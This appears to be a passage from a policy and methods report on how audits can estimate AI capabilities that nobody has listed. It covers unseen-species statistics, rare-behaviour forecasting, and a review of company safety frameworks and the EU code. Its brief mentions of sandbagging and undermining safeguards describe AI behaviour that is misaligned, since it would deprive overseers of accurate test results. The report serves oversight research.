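A feature that exists in only one model doesn't prove that the other model lacks the corresponding ability. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this point about their own results, since Llama may have learned all about the Chinese Communist Party but represent the subject differently. Steering shows that a feature influences what a model writes, but not that what it writes is correct. If strengthening a feature makes a model name a writer for each unsigned text, the auditor still has to check the names, because the model may only have become more likely to guess.

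Someone also has to say what the feature is, which brings back the vocabulary the search was meant to avoid. Burnell and colleagues classed TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, as a test of domain knowledge, but scores on it depended mostly on the factor they called reasoning. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* found a factor that mainly reflected the same benchmark and named it "misconception resistance". These analyses used different models and tests, but in both, the researchers named the factor after what they thought the tests measured.

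Automatic naming has the same problem. The crosscoder's labelling program described one GPT-OSS feature as about OpenAI in general, but steering showed that the feature made the model say it was ChatGPT. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used automatic descriptions to choose which features to investigate, keeping those that sounded potentially concerning. They would have passed over a feature for recognising anonymous writers if the program had labelled it "newspaper columns".

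Schut and colleagues argue that any verbal description of a new concept will resemble existing ones, because words are tied to ideas that people already have, so they taught with examples alone. An auditor could similarly collect texts that strongly activate an unexplained feature, train a weaker model on the stronger model's answers to some of them, and test it on the rest. If the weaker model improves more than it does after training on random texts, the examples probably share something that can be learned, even if nobody can name it yet. The auditor would still need answers from an independent source to tell whether the weaker model had learned a skill or only picked up a habit of the stronger model.

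The auditor could then record the feature by number, with its examples and test results, and leave it unnamed. A manager deciding whether to release the model would find "feature 48,213" hard to act on, but a misleading name could be worse, because people might stop investigating a feature that seemed familiar.

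## How can an audit estimate what it has not found?

When a search for abilities ends, the auditor has a list of the abilities found but no direct way to see which ones are missing. Ecologists call this the *unseen-species problem*. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wondered how many new species he would catch in another two years. The best clue is the number of species a collector has caught only once or twice.

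### Abilities seen once or twice

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 transcripts at random from a log and records the main ability each one shows. Some abilities appear hundreds of times, 30 appear twice, and 60 appear once. The auditor wants to know the chance that the next transcript will show an ability that isn't in the sample.

Imagine setting aside one of the 1,000 transcripts at random and treating it as the next one. Its ability is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 60 that appear once. The chance of picking such a transcript is 60/1,000, or 6%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers during the Second World War:

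$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. With these figures, a rough 95% range is 4% to 8%.

Some of the unseen abilities behind that 6% may already have a heading in the auditor's taxonomy. If only 12 of the 60 fit no heading, the chance that the next transcript shows a new ability with no heading is about 1.2%.

The estimate concerns how often unseen abilities occur, not how many there are. Sixty abilities that each occur once in 1,000 transcripts would account for 6% of transcripts, but so would 6,000 that each occur once in 100,000. The statistician Anne Chao found a minimum for the number. If every ability appeared $\lambda$ times on average, the numbers of abilities seen zero times, once and twice would be in the ratio $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. The number never seen would then be

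$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{60^2}{2 \times 30} = 60.$$

Some abilities are much rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the sample. The auditor has therefore probably missed at least 60 abilities, and perhaps far more.

### Comparing two searches

Another method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some, mark them, let them go, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

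Suppose one team of auditors finds 100 abilities, a second team finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first team found half of the abilities on the second team's list. If the two searches were independent, it probably found about half of everything, so there are about 200 abilities in all (100 × 80 / 40). Together the teams found 140, which leaves about 60 that neither found.

Real searches are seldom independent, because some abilities are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 abilities, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 100 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 100 hard ones. Each team will find about 90, and about 65 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 125. Since the teams have found about 115 between them, they would conclude that about 10 are missing, when the true number is about 85. An ability that neither team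 could find, perhaps because both tested only text, doesn't affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high, for example if the teams divide the work, with one testing text and the other images, so that their lists hardly overlap. Two runs of the same language model would be a poor pair of searches because they tend to propose similar tests. People reading logs and a program inventing tasks would probably be a better pair, provided both could in principle find the same abilities.

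### A trial in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to fuzzers, which are programs that try to crash software by running it on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Each path an input could take through the code counted as a "species". In 12 hours, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library and found 447 paths that exactly one input took. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Without this estimate, someone watching the fuzzer could only judge that chance from the time since the last new path, and the result could change 10,000-fold within seconds.

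Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and Chao's formula gave a total of about 6,370. At 24 hours the formula gave about 5,200. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. It had also almost stopped finding more, so the 12-hour estimate looks too high. The estimates probably varied because the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, which changes its chance of finding any given path as it runs.

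Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. For four programs, the average estimate of the total came within 10% of the reference figure in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. Nobody knows the true totals for certain, but an 800-hour run on one of those two provides a check. At 100 hours the fuzzer had found 7,656 paths on average, which the formula estimated to be 66% of the total. By 800 hours it had found 10,846, so the true share at 100 hours was at most 71%.

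### Estimating what a language model hasn't said

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related estimate on nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and counted two names as one theorem if both led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they collected 100 times as many additional answers.

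GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. Adding the estimated number of unseen theorems raised the totals to 1,064 and 1,189, which put GPT-4o ahead. The gap between the number named and the estimated total was sometimes much larger. One Llama model named 1,777 human diseases, and its estimated total was 7,564.

Looking that far ahead is risky. The basic formula for the number of new kinds in $t$ times as many further observations is

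$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots,$$

where $f_3$ is the number seen three times. For the auditor with 1,000 transcripts, the prediction for another 1,000 begins 60 − 30. For another 100,000 it begins 6,000 − 300,000, and tiny errors in the counts can swamp the answer. The researchers used a smoothed version that gives the later terms less weight.

They tested it by hiding between half and three quarters of the answers and predicting how many new theorems these contained. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated by at most three times the sample size, whereas the published totals extrapolate by 100 times. Böhme cites advice from ecology to extrapolate no further than twice the original sample size. The change in the models' ranking is therefore plausible but not well established.

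Clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, so the estimate describes what a model would say in reply to one kind of prompt. The researchers also acknowledge that a model can name a theorem without understanding it. An auditor counting abilities would have to test each one, which takes much longer than looking up a name.

### Which sample, and what counts as different?

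The Good–Turing and Chao estimates require independent draws from the distribution of uses the auditor is worried about. For ordinary use, OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations comes fairly close, and Williams and colleagues found that it stays informative with public collections of chats, which outside auditors can obtain. A random sample of ordinary chats is unsuitable if the concern is a government trying to unmask its critics.

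An estimate also applies only to the search that produced it. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's method to estimate how many useful prompt fragments they hadn't found. They collected fragments from the web, a language model's suggestions and a program that improves prompts. They warn that the estimate covers fragments this process has not yet drawn, not fragments that no process could find.

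In Automated Capability Discovery, 20% of proposed tasks still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. The model that invents the tests sees earlier tasks and has to propose something different, so this rate depends on how well it follows that instruction and how strict the novelty filter is. Because the proposals aren't independent, the rate is not a Good–Turing estimate, and the share of the subject model's abilities that remains undiscovered could be much higher or lower.

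The auditor also needs agreed rules for what counts as a different ability, because those rules affect the estimate. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted data from wearable motion sensors by activity alone, such as walking, which gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each refinement raised the estimated share of use that fell in categories with too little data, although the data hadn't changed.

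The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the auditor groups abilities. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds 60 abilities that each appear once, which gives an estimate of 6%. Ten of the remaining transcripts each show the model identifying a different type of anonymous writer. If the auditor counts these as one ability, it appears ten times and the estimate stays at 6%. If the auditor counts identifying columnists, bloggers, novelists and so on as separate abilities, ten more abilities appear once and the estimate rises to 7%. An auditor who sets the grouping rules after seeing the transcripts can therefore choose them to get a preferred estimate.

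### What a clean result is worth

If a particular ability appears in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance that an auditor never sees it in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so statisticians use $3/n$ as a 95% upper limit on $p$ when the ability has not been seen. This is called the *rule of three*.

After 3,000 trials without a case, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 10,000 cases. An auditor would need three million trials without a case to bring that upper estimate down to ten.

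These figures assume that reviewers recognise the ability whenever it appears. If they notice it only one time in five, the limit after 3,000 trials is about 0.5%, or 50,000 cases in ten million uses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate, relative to 0.05%, by only 23%. Fairly small benchmarks are therefore useful for common harms, and Kaur argues that critics who dismiss them go too far.

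A skilled tester can learn more from fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a procedure would draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt would cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. But a tester can design such a procedure only for an ability that somebody has already thought of.

### Deciding when to stop

If an auditor recalculates an ordinary upper limit after every transcript and stops as soon as it looks low enough, they will stop too early more often than the stated 5% of the time. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit that remains valid however often the auditor checks it. They apply it to new kinds of failure, but it would work the same way for new abilities.

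The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, such as 1%. The gambler starts with \$1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1% or more, the gambler doesn't gain on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20. If the money does reach \$20, the auditor therefore has good reason to believe the chance has fallen below 1%.

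Reaching that point takes about 300 consecutive sessions without a new failure, which agrees with the rule of three. A single new failure would nearly bankrupt this gambler, so the actual method averages over many gamblers who bet different amounts and start at different times. It also works when the auditor deliberately tests some tasks more often than people use them, if the auditor knows how much more often.

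The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They designed the limit on the chance of a new kind of failure to hold throughout 95% of runs, and it held throughout 97.3% of simulated runs of 3,000 sessions. It was also tighter than the limits they calculated from the Good–Turing estimate. Even so, an auditor needed to review 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%, which is a fairly weak assurance. The number was this high mainly because there were so many rare kinds of failure.

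### Forecasting rare behaviours

If an auditor can name a behaviour, tests may give some warning of it before it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a question it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can calculate the chance of a specific sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

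Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a chance of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-5}$. The number in the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 4.2 for 10,000 and 3.5 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest-risk questions in their test.

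Researchers tested whether a small sample of questions could forecast the highest risk in a much larger set, using Claude models and questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But across all the sample sizes they tested, the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

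Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any answer that a judge model would classify as harmful. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, which takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They also found that the results could predict the average and worst risks on questions they hadn't tested.

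Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users' questions change after release. An auditor must also define the behaviour before using either method, so both can help the auditor judge how often a listed danger will occur but can't reveal an unlisted one.

### How dangerous is the unseen part?

An unseen share of one in a million might include a new way to make a weapon, which would make it more dangerous than a share of 6% consisting entirely of harmless tricks. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that gives more weight to dangerous categories, but an auditor can't choose a weight for an ability without knowing what it is.

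## What do company frameworks and the EU's code require for unlisted capabilities?

Many AI companies have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that names the severe dangers the company will test for, the results that would trigger extra precautions, and who decides whether to release a model. Almost none of these frameworks commit the company to looking for dangers that aren't on its list. The EU's code of practice goes further, but it ties open-ended testing to risks the company has already identified.

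### What twelve companies promise

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

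One score covers the search for unknown risks before a model's release. For full marks, a company's framework must specify how much time, access and expertise the testers will have, and why that is enough. Internal testing makes up 70% of this score and external testing 30%. A separate score covers monitoring for new risks after release.

| Company | Overall score | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release |
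|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon and G42 received credit in the third column for indicating that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA received credit for saying it may test for "emerging risks". On SaferAI's scale, 10% means that a company barely acknowledges the subject in its framework, so even the highest-scoring companies didn't describe a process. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework.

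Meta did much better on monitoring after release. Its framework describes periodic workshops on possible threats and allows for new kinds of risk, with new tests for them. Of the twelve, it comes closest to an open taxonomy. But Meta doesn't say how often it will hold the workshops, and it adds a new danger only if a model could enable a harmful scenario from start to finish, so a model that made only the hardest step of an attack easy might not qualify. xAI's framework mentions monitoring how people use its models, but apparently only for the kinds of risk it already covers.

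SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind 10% each for having a way to add newly discovered risks to their frameworks. It found that neither framework had a clear process for making revisions when a new risk is discovered. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework listed what the company would monitor after release, including attempted misuse and the results of continued testing, but the third version refers only to "post-market monitoring". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, so Anthropic's scores may be out of date.

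The study's main limitation is that it scores written commitments, not what companies do. OpenAI searches replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted, yet both companies score zero on finding unknown risks. SaferAI also gave no credit for open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022, because the company might have stopped since. Scores can also be too generous. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

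SaferAI itself gives little weight to the search for new risks. The two scores in the table make up 6.25% of the total, so a framework could score almost 94% without mentioning unlisted risks.

### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI used to promise a search for unlisted risks. While the company was still writing its framework, Aleksander Madry, who led its Preparedness team, told the US Senate about a "dedicated workstream" for risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

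It published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It described this list as almost certainly incomplete and gave a procedure for extending it:

1. The Preparedness team watches for new dangers, partly by following research and monitoring misuse.
2. If the team finds one, it makes a case for a new category in its monthly report, with proposed wording and the evidence for and against.
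3. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the case.
4. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can overrule it.

The team could also ask for a faster decision if a severe risk developed quickly. The framework formally left its taxonomy open and made a named team responsible for it. It gave much less detail about the search, such as how many people would work on it or what they would ask a model to do.

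The framework also included a sample scorecard, with invented results, that listed "Unknown Unknowns" in its own row and rated it "Low". For the other four rows, the framework listed tests that might justify the rating, such as whether a model helps professionals find flaws in web servers. It listed none for unknown unknowns, and it is hard to see what such a test could be. A manager who saw the "Low" rating might have thought that someone had measured the risk.

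The workstream's best-known product was a public contest. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* offered \$25,000 in credits for using the company's models to each of the ten people who best described a less obvious way to cause a catastrophe with AI. OpenAI also hoped to recruit staff from among them. Hundreds of people entered, and the winning ideas included causing plane crashes by accessing radio frequencies, interfering with patients' medical doses, and identifying private information that people had discussed or released in public. The last is close to the ability to unmask anonymous writers.

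About 70% of the entrants, however, emphasized persuasion, which was already one of OpenAI's four categories, even though the judges rewarded originality. Models also tend to return to familiar ideas when asked to invent new tests. The contest collected ideas about harm, some with working demonstrations, but didn't systematically explore what any model could do.

### What replaced it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revision of April 2025, has no workstream for unknown unknowns. Its change log lists twelve changes, but this isn't one of them. The revision says that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and it tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

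- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
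- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said other policies would cover it.

The second criterion has a practical purpose, because the framework requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, and nobody can apply that rule without a way to tell when this has happened. But the results of some abilities are hard to check, such as judging which employees would accept a bribe. Under this criterion, OpenAI couldn't track such an ability without a convincing test, however harmful it seemed.

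To deal with some of these cases, the revision added five "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to developing better tests for them. This is a sensible way to handle what this report calls untested capabilities, but it only covers capabilities that somebody has already named.

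The list of tracked categories in OpenAI's revised framework could still change, because OpenAI says it will review them periodically and when it learns significant new information. But the framework no longer makes anyone responsible for looking for that information.

### Was the workstream worth having?

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* strongly criticizes the revision but welcomes the removal of the item on unknown unknowns. A footnote says the item "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it", without further argument.

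OpenAI ran the contest and says that it revealed new types of risk, but there is little sign that the workstream changed the list of categories. Most of the categories that look new in 2025 came from dividing old ones. Self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication had been part of model autonomy, and nuclear weapons had been grouped with biological and chemical ones. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are more likely to be new discoveries, though the revision doesn't connect them with the workstream.

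Rating unknown dangers "Low" didn't make sense, but paying people to look for them did, because a company can carefully check everything it would naturally think of and still miss something important, as Madry says in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objects to the revision on similar grounds, because it applies only to dangers that are specific, named and measurable.

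A better argument against the workstream is that a vague promise can mislead, since readers of the 2023 framework could reasonably have assumed that a team was searching all the time. But that is a reason to make the promise more specific. A search also need not be expensive. The contest's prizes came to at most \$250,000 in credits, and an automated search can cost far less.

### Persuasion comes back

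OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in Europe and California (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The older framework remains in force.

These are the four risks on the EU's fixed list, and some of the definitions match almost word for word. Harmful manipulation covers much of what OpenAI had called persuasion and removed a year earlier. It presumably returned because the EU's code names it. Even a fixed list can therefore be useful, because it stops a company from dropping a category it finds hard to measure.

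OpenAI still hasn't worked out how to assess manipulation. It has defined three levels of capability for each of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Listing manipulation as a risk without an established test is better than leaving it out, but for now a model's ability to manipulate people could grow without crossing any threshold.

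### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's part on severe risks, applies only to these models. Its drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

Measure 2.1 sets out how a company decides which risks to study. Every signatory must assess the four risks listed in Appendix 1.4. The company must also compile its own list of further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To do this, it has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including accidents and near misses, as well as information from literature reviews, expert interviews and the EU's AI Office. It then decides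 which of the risks on its list are "systemic".

Suppose a company learns that its model can unmask anonymous writers. The code's examples of risks to consider include privacy and freedom of expression, so the ability belongs on the company's initial list. To count as systemic, the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The company makes this judgement itself, so it could end its assessment by arguing that older models can also unmask writers or that the effect on the market is small.

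If the company classifies the risk as systemic, the code is more flexible than OpenAI's 2025 framework. A company must define measurable levels of capability for the four fixed risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if such levels aren't suitable. The company may go ahead only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable, so a risk that is hard to measure can still prevent a release.

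This process helps only once the company knows about the ability. Measure 3.2 comes closest to requiring a search for unknown abilities. Under it, a company's tests must include open-ended testing to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is part of analysing each risk the company has already identified, and its purpose is to understand that risk better. On a narrow reading, testers studying cyber offence should look for unexpected ways the model could help a hacker, but would have no duty to test whether it can tell who wrote a newspaper column.

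A broader reading is also reasonable. The code says that companies should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The identification process must also take account of relevant information about the model. If a tester studying cyber offence notices that the model can name anonymous writers, the company should consider this the next time it compiles its list. But the tester has to recognise that the observation matters. The code asks for teams with expertise in the particular risk under study, and a computer security specialist may pay little attention when the model correctly guesses who wrote an anonymous column.

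Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, when people have discovered many unexpected capabilities. Its examples of suitable methods include collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, following social media, and analysing usage in ways that protect privacy. OpenAI would have quickly learned of o3's skill with photographs by following social media.

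The same measure requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any step-by-step reasoning the models produce. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside access may do more to reveal unlisted abilities than the clause on open-ended testing, because outsiders bring their own ideas about what to try. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and might pick only specialists in the four fixed risks.

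The code also requires a company to explain in a change log how and why it has revised its framework. If this rule had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, the company would have had to explain why it dropped the search for unknown unknowns.

### How anyone would know

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on these models, but a duty to look for unexpected capabilities will still be hard to enforce. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but doesn't specify how much of that time should go to open-ended testing. A company could spend only an afternoon on it and still report that it had done open-ended testing.

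The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of a company's tests, so it could notice this. The public is less likely to, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and test reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The AI Office may still have trouble spotting what a company has missed. When the Commission published the code, the chairs who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended creating a dedicated unit.

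According to SaferAI, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to \$1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This makes it harder for a company to ignore its promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a company that commits to a continuous search for unknown dangers takes on a legal risk if the search lapses, which it could avoid by leaving the commitment out of its framework.

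The size of the harm matters too. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which it wrote partly to comply with this law, gives as examples of severe harm a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than \$1 billion in losses. A government that used a model to unmask its critics one at a time over several years might never cause an incident of that size.

Companies could make promises that are easier to check. A framework could state how many days of open-ended testing each model will receive, which version the testers will use, and how many of them will come from outside the company. It could also commit the company to publishing the new categories it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them. A regulator could verify all of this without first deciding whether the search was good enough.

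## Do closed taxonomies systematically miss the capabilities that matter most for safety?

Company frameworks and the EU's code rely mainly on fixed lists of dangers, and any fixed list will leave some abilities out. The more worrying claim, that such lists will tend to leave out the abilities that could do the most harm, is much harder to establish.

### A gap is not a bias

If the claim is true, a list is more likely to miss a severe ability than any other kind:

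$$\Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{severe}) > \Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{not severe}).$$

Suppose a model has 200 abilities, 20 of which could do severe harm, and two auditors each write a list.

| | Severe abilities missed | Other abilities missed |
|---|---|---|
| First list | 4 of 20 (20%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Second list | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 180 (3%) |

The first list omits four severe abilities, but it isn't biased against them, because it omits a much larger share of the others. Most people would rather rely on the second list, which is biased against severe abilities but omits only two. Bias still matters, because if something about how people write lists makes them overlook severe abilities, a longer list written in the same way will probably have the same weakness.

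Luck can look like bias when the numbers are this small. An auditor who has a 20% chance of overlooking each ability, regardless of severity, still has about a 9% chance of missing seven or more of the 20 severe ones. Showing that lists *systematically* miss severe abilities would require results from many lists or a convincing account of the cause.

They would also need a measure of severity that doesn't come from the list itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of extreme risks such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A tool that helped governments unmask their critics might qualify as the third kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm,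 and only 14 of those gave principled grounds for the levels. Nobody can currently calculate the two probabilities in the formula.

"Missed" is ambiguous too, since a capability can be unlisted or merely untested. Most of the available evidence concerns untested capabilities.

### Are severe abilities harder to test?

Closed taxonomies can be expected to have gaps, partly because people tend to list what they can measure. OpenAI's 2025 framework made measurability a formal condition for tracking a danger. People also tend to list what humans already do, which is how an ability like recognising race in X-rays escapes notice. Researchers who look inside models have a similar habit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that networks may use concepts that people have no words for, but that most of this research concerns concepts people readily understand.

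These habits explain why lists are incomplete, but they don't by themselves explain why lists would be more likely to miss abilities that could cause severe harm. Harmless abilities, such as writing a moving poem, can also be hard to measure. The lists would be biased only if dangerous abilities were harder to measure than most.

In some ways they do. Testers can't let a model help cause an epidemic to see whether it can, so they have to use harmless substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September, describes several. In one, the model predicts how a virus that infects only bacteria will mutate over 30 days. OpenAI says this skill isn't directly relevant to a threat, but more advanced versions might be. The test had no obvious pass mark, so OpenAI set a preliminary one using a baseline, internal discussion and a survey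 of 14 outside experts.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes dangerous abilities harder to measure than harmless ones such as crossword solving. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the score is 90%. The true figure is presumably between the two, so it's unclear from this test whether the model reaches the warning level. For its most serious biological tests, OpenAI also uses a version of the model trained not to refuse.

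This is a fairly good argument that severe abilities are more likely to be *untested*, but not that they are more likely to be unlisted, since biological weapons appear on almost every list.

However, CSIS points out that developers' training methods favour skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. A program can check whether code works, so a developer can reward the model for success millions of times, and an auditor can use the same kind of check in a test. The abilities that improve fastest therefore tend to be ones that auditors can score. This helps explain why cyberattacks became a practical concern before political manipulation did. The pattern is less reassuring about skills that models pick up as a by-product of other training, such as guessing who wrote a text.

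### Is the next model a stronger version of the last?

Lun Wang argued in May 2026 that evaluations assume a new model has the same kinds of skills as the previous one. If that assumption is wrong, an audit built around the previous model's skills will measure how much each has improved but miss a new kind of skill. For example, an auditor might find that each new model writes better essays but never test whether it can identify who wrote an essay.

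This resembles an older dispute about *emergent abilities*. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, small language models did no better than chance, but performance rose quickly once models passed a certain size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists as examples arithmetic with long numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly.

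Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the point formally. Let $Z_s$ be a model's underlying score at size $s$, and let $\tau$ be the pass mark. A pass-or-fail test reports only

$$A_s = \Pr(Z_s > \tau),$$

which can change sharply even if the underlying scores change smoothly.

A task with ten steps shows a similar effect. If the model has to get every step right, and its successes are independent, its chance of completing the task is the tenth power of its chance on one step:

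| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who recorded only the right-hand column would see almost no change and then a sudden jump, even though the left-hand column rises by the same amount each time. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Schaeffer and colleagues found that smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct next word, often improve predictably as models get larger.

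Later work supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, falls below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du's team still saw this threshold with continuous measures. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, whatever their size.

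The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a much larger analysis by Sun and Wang. They examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. They argue that most evidence for sudden jumps came from a few famous models.

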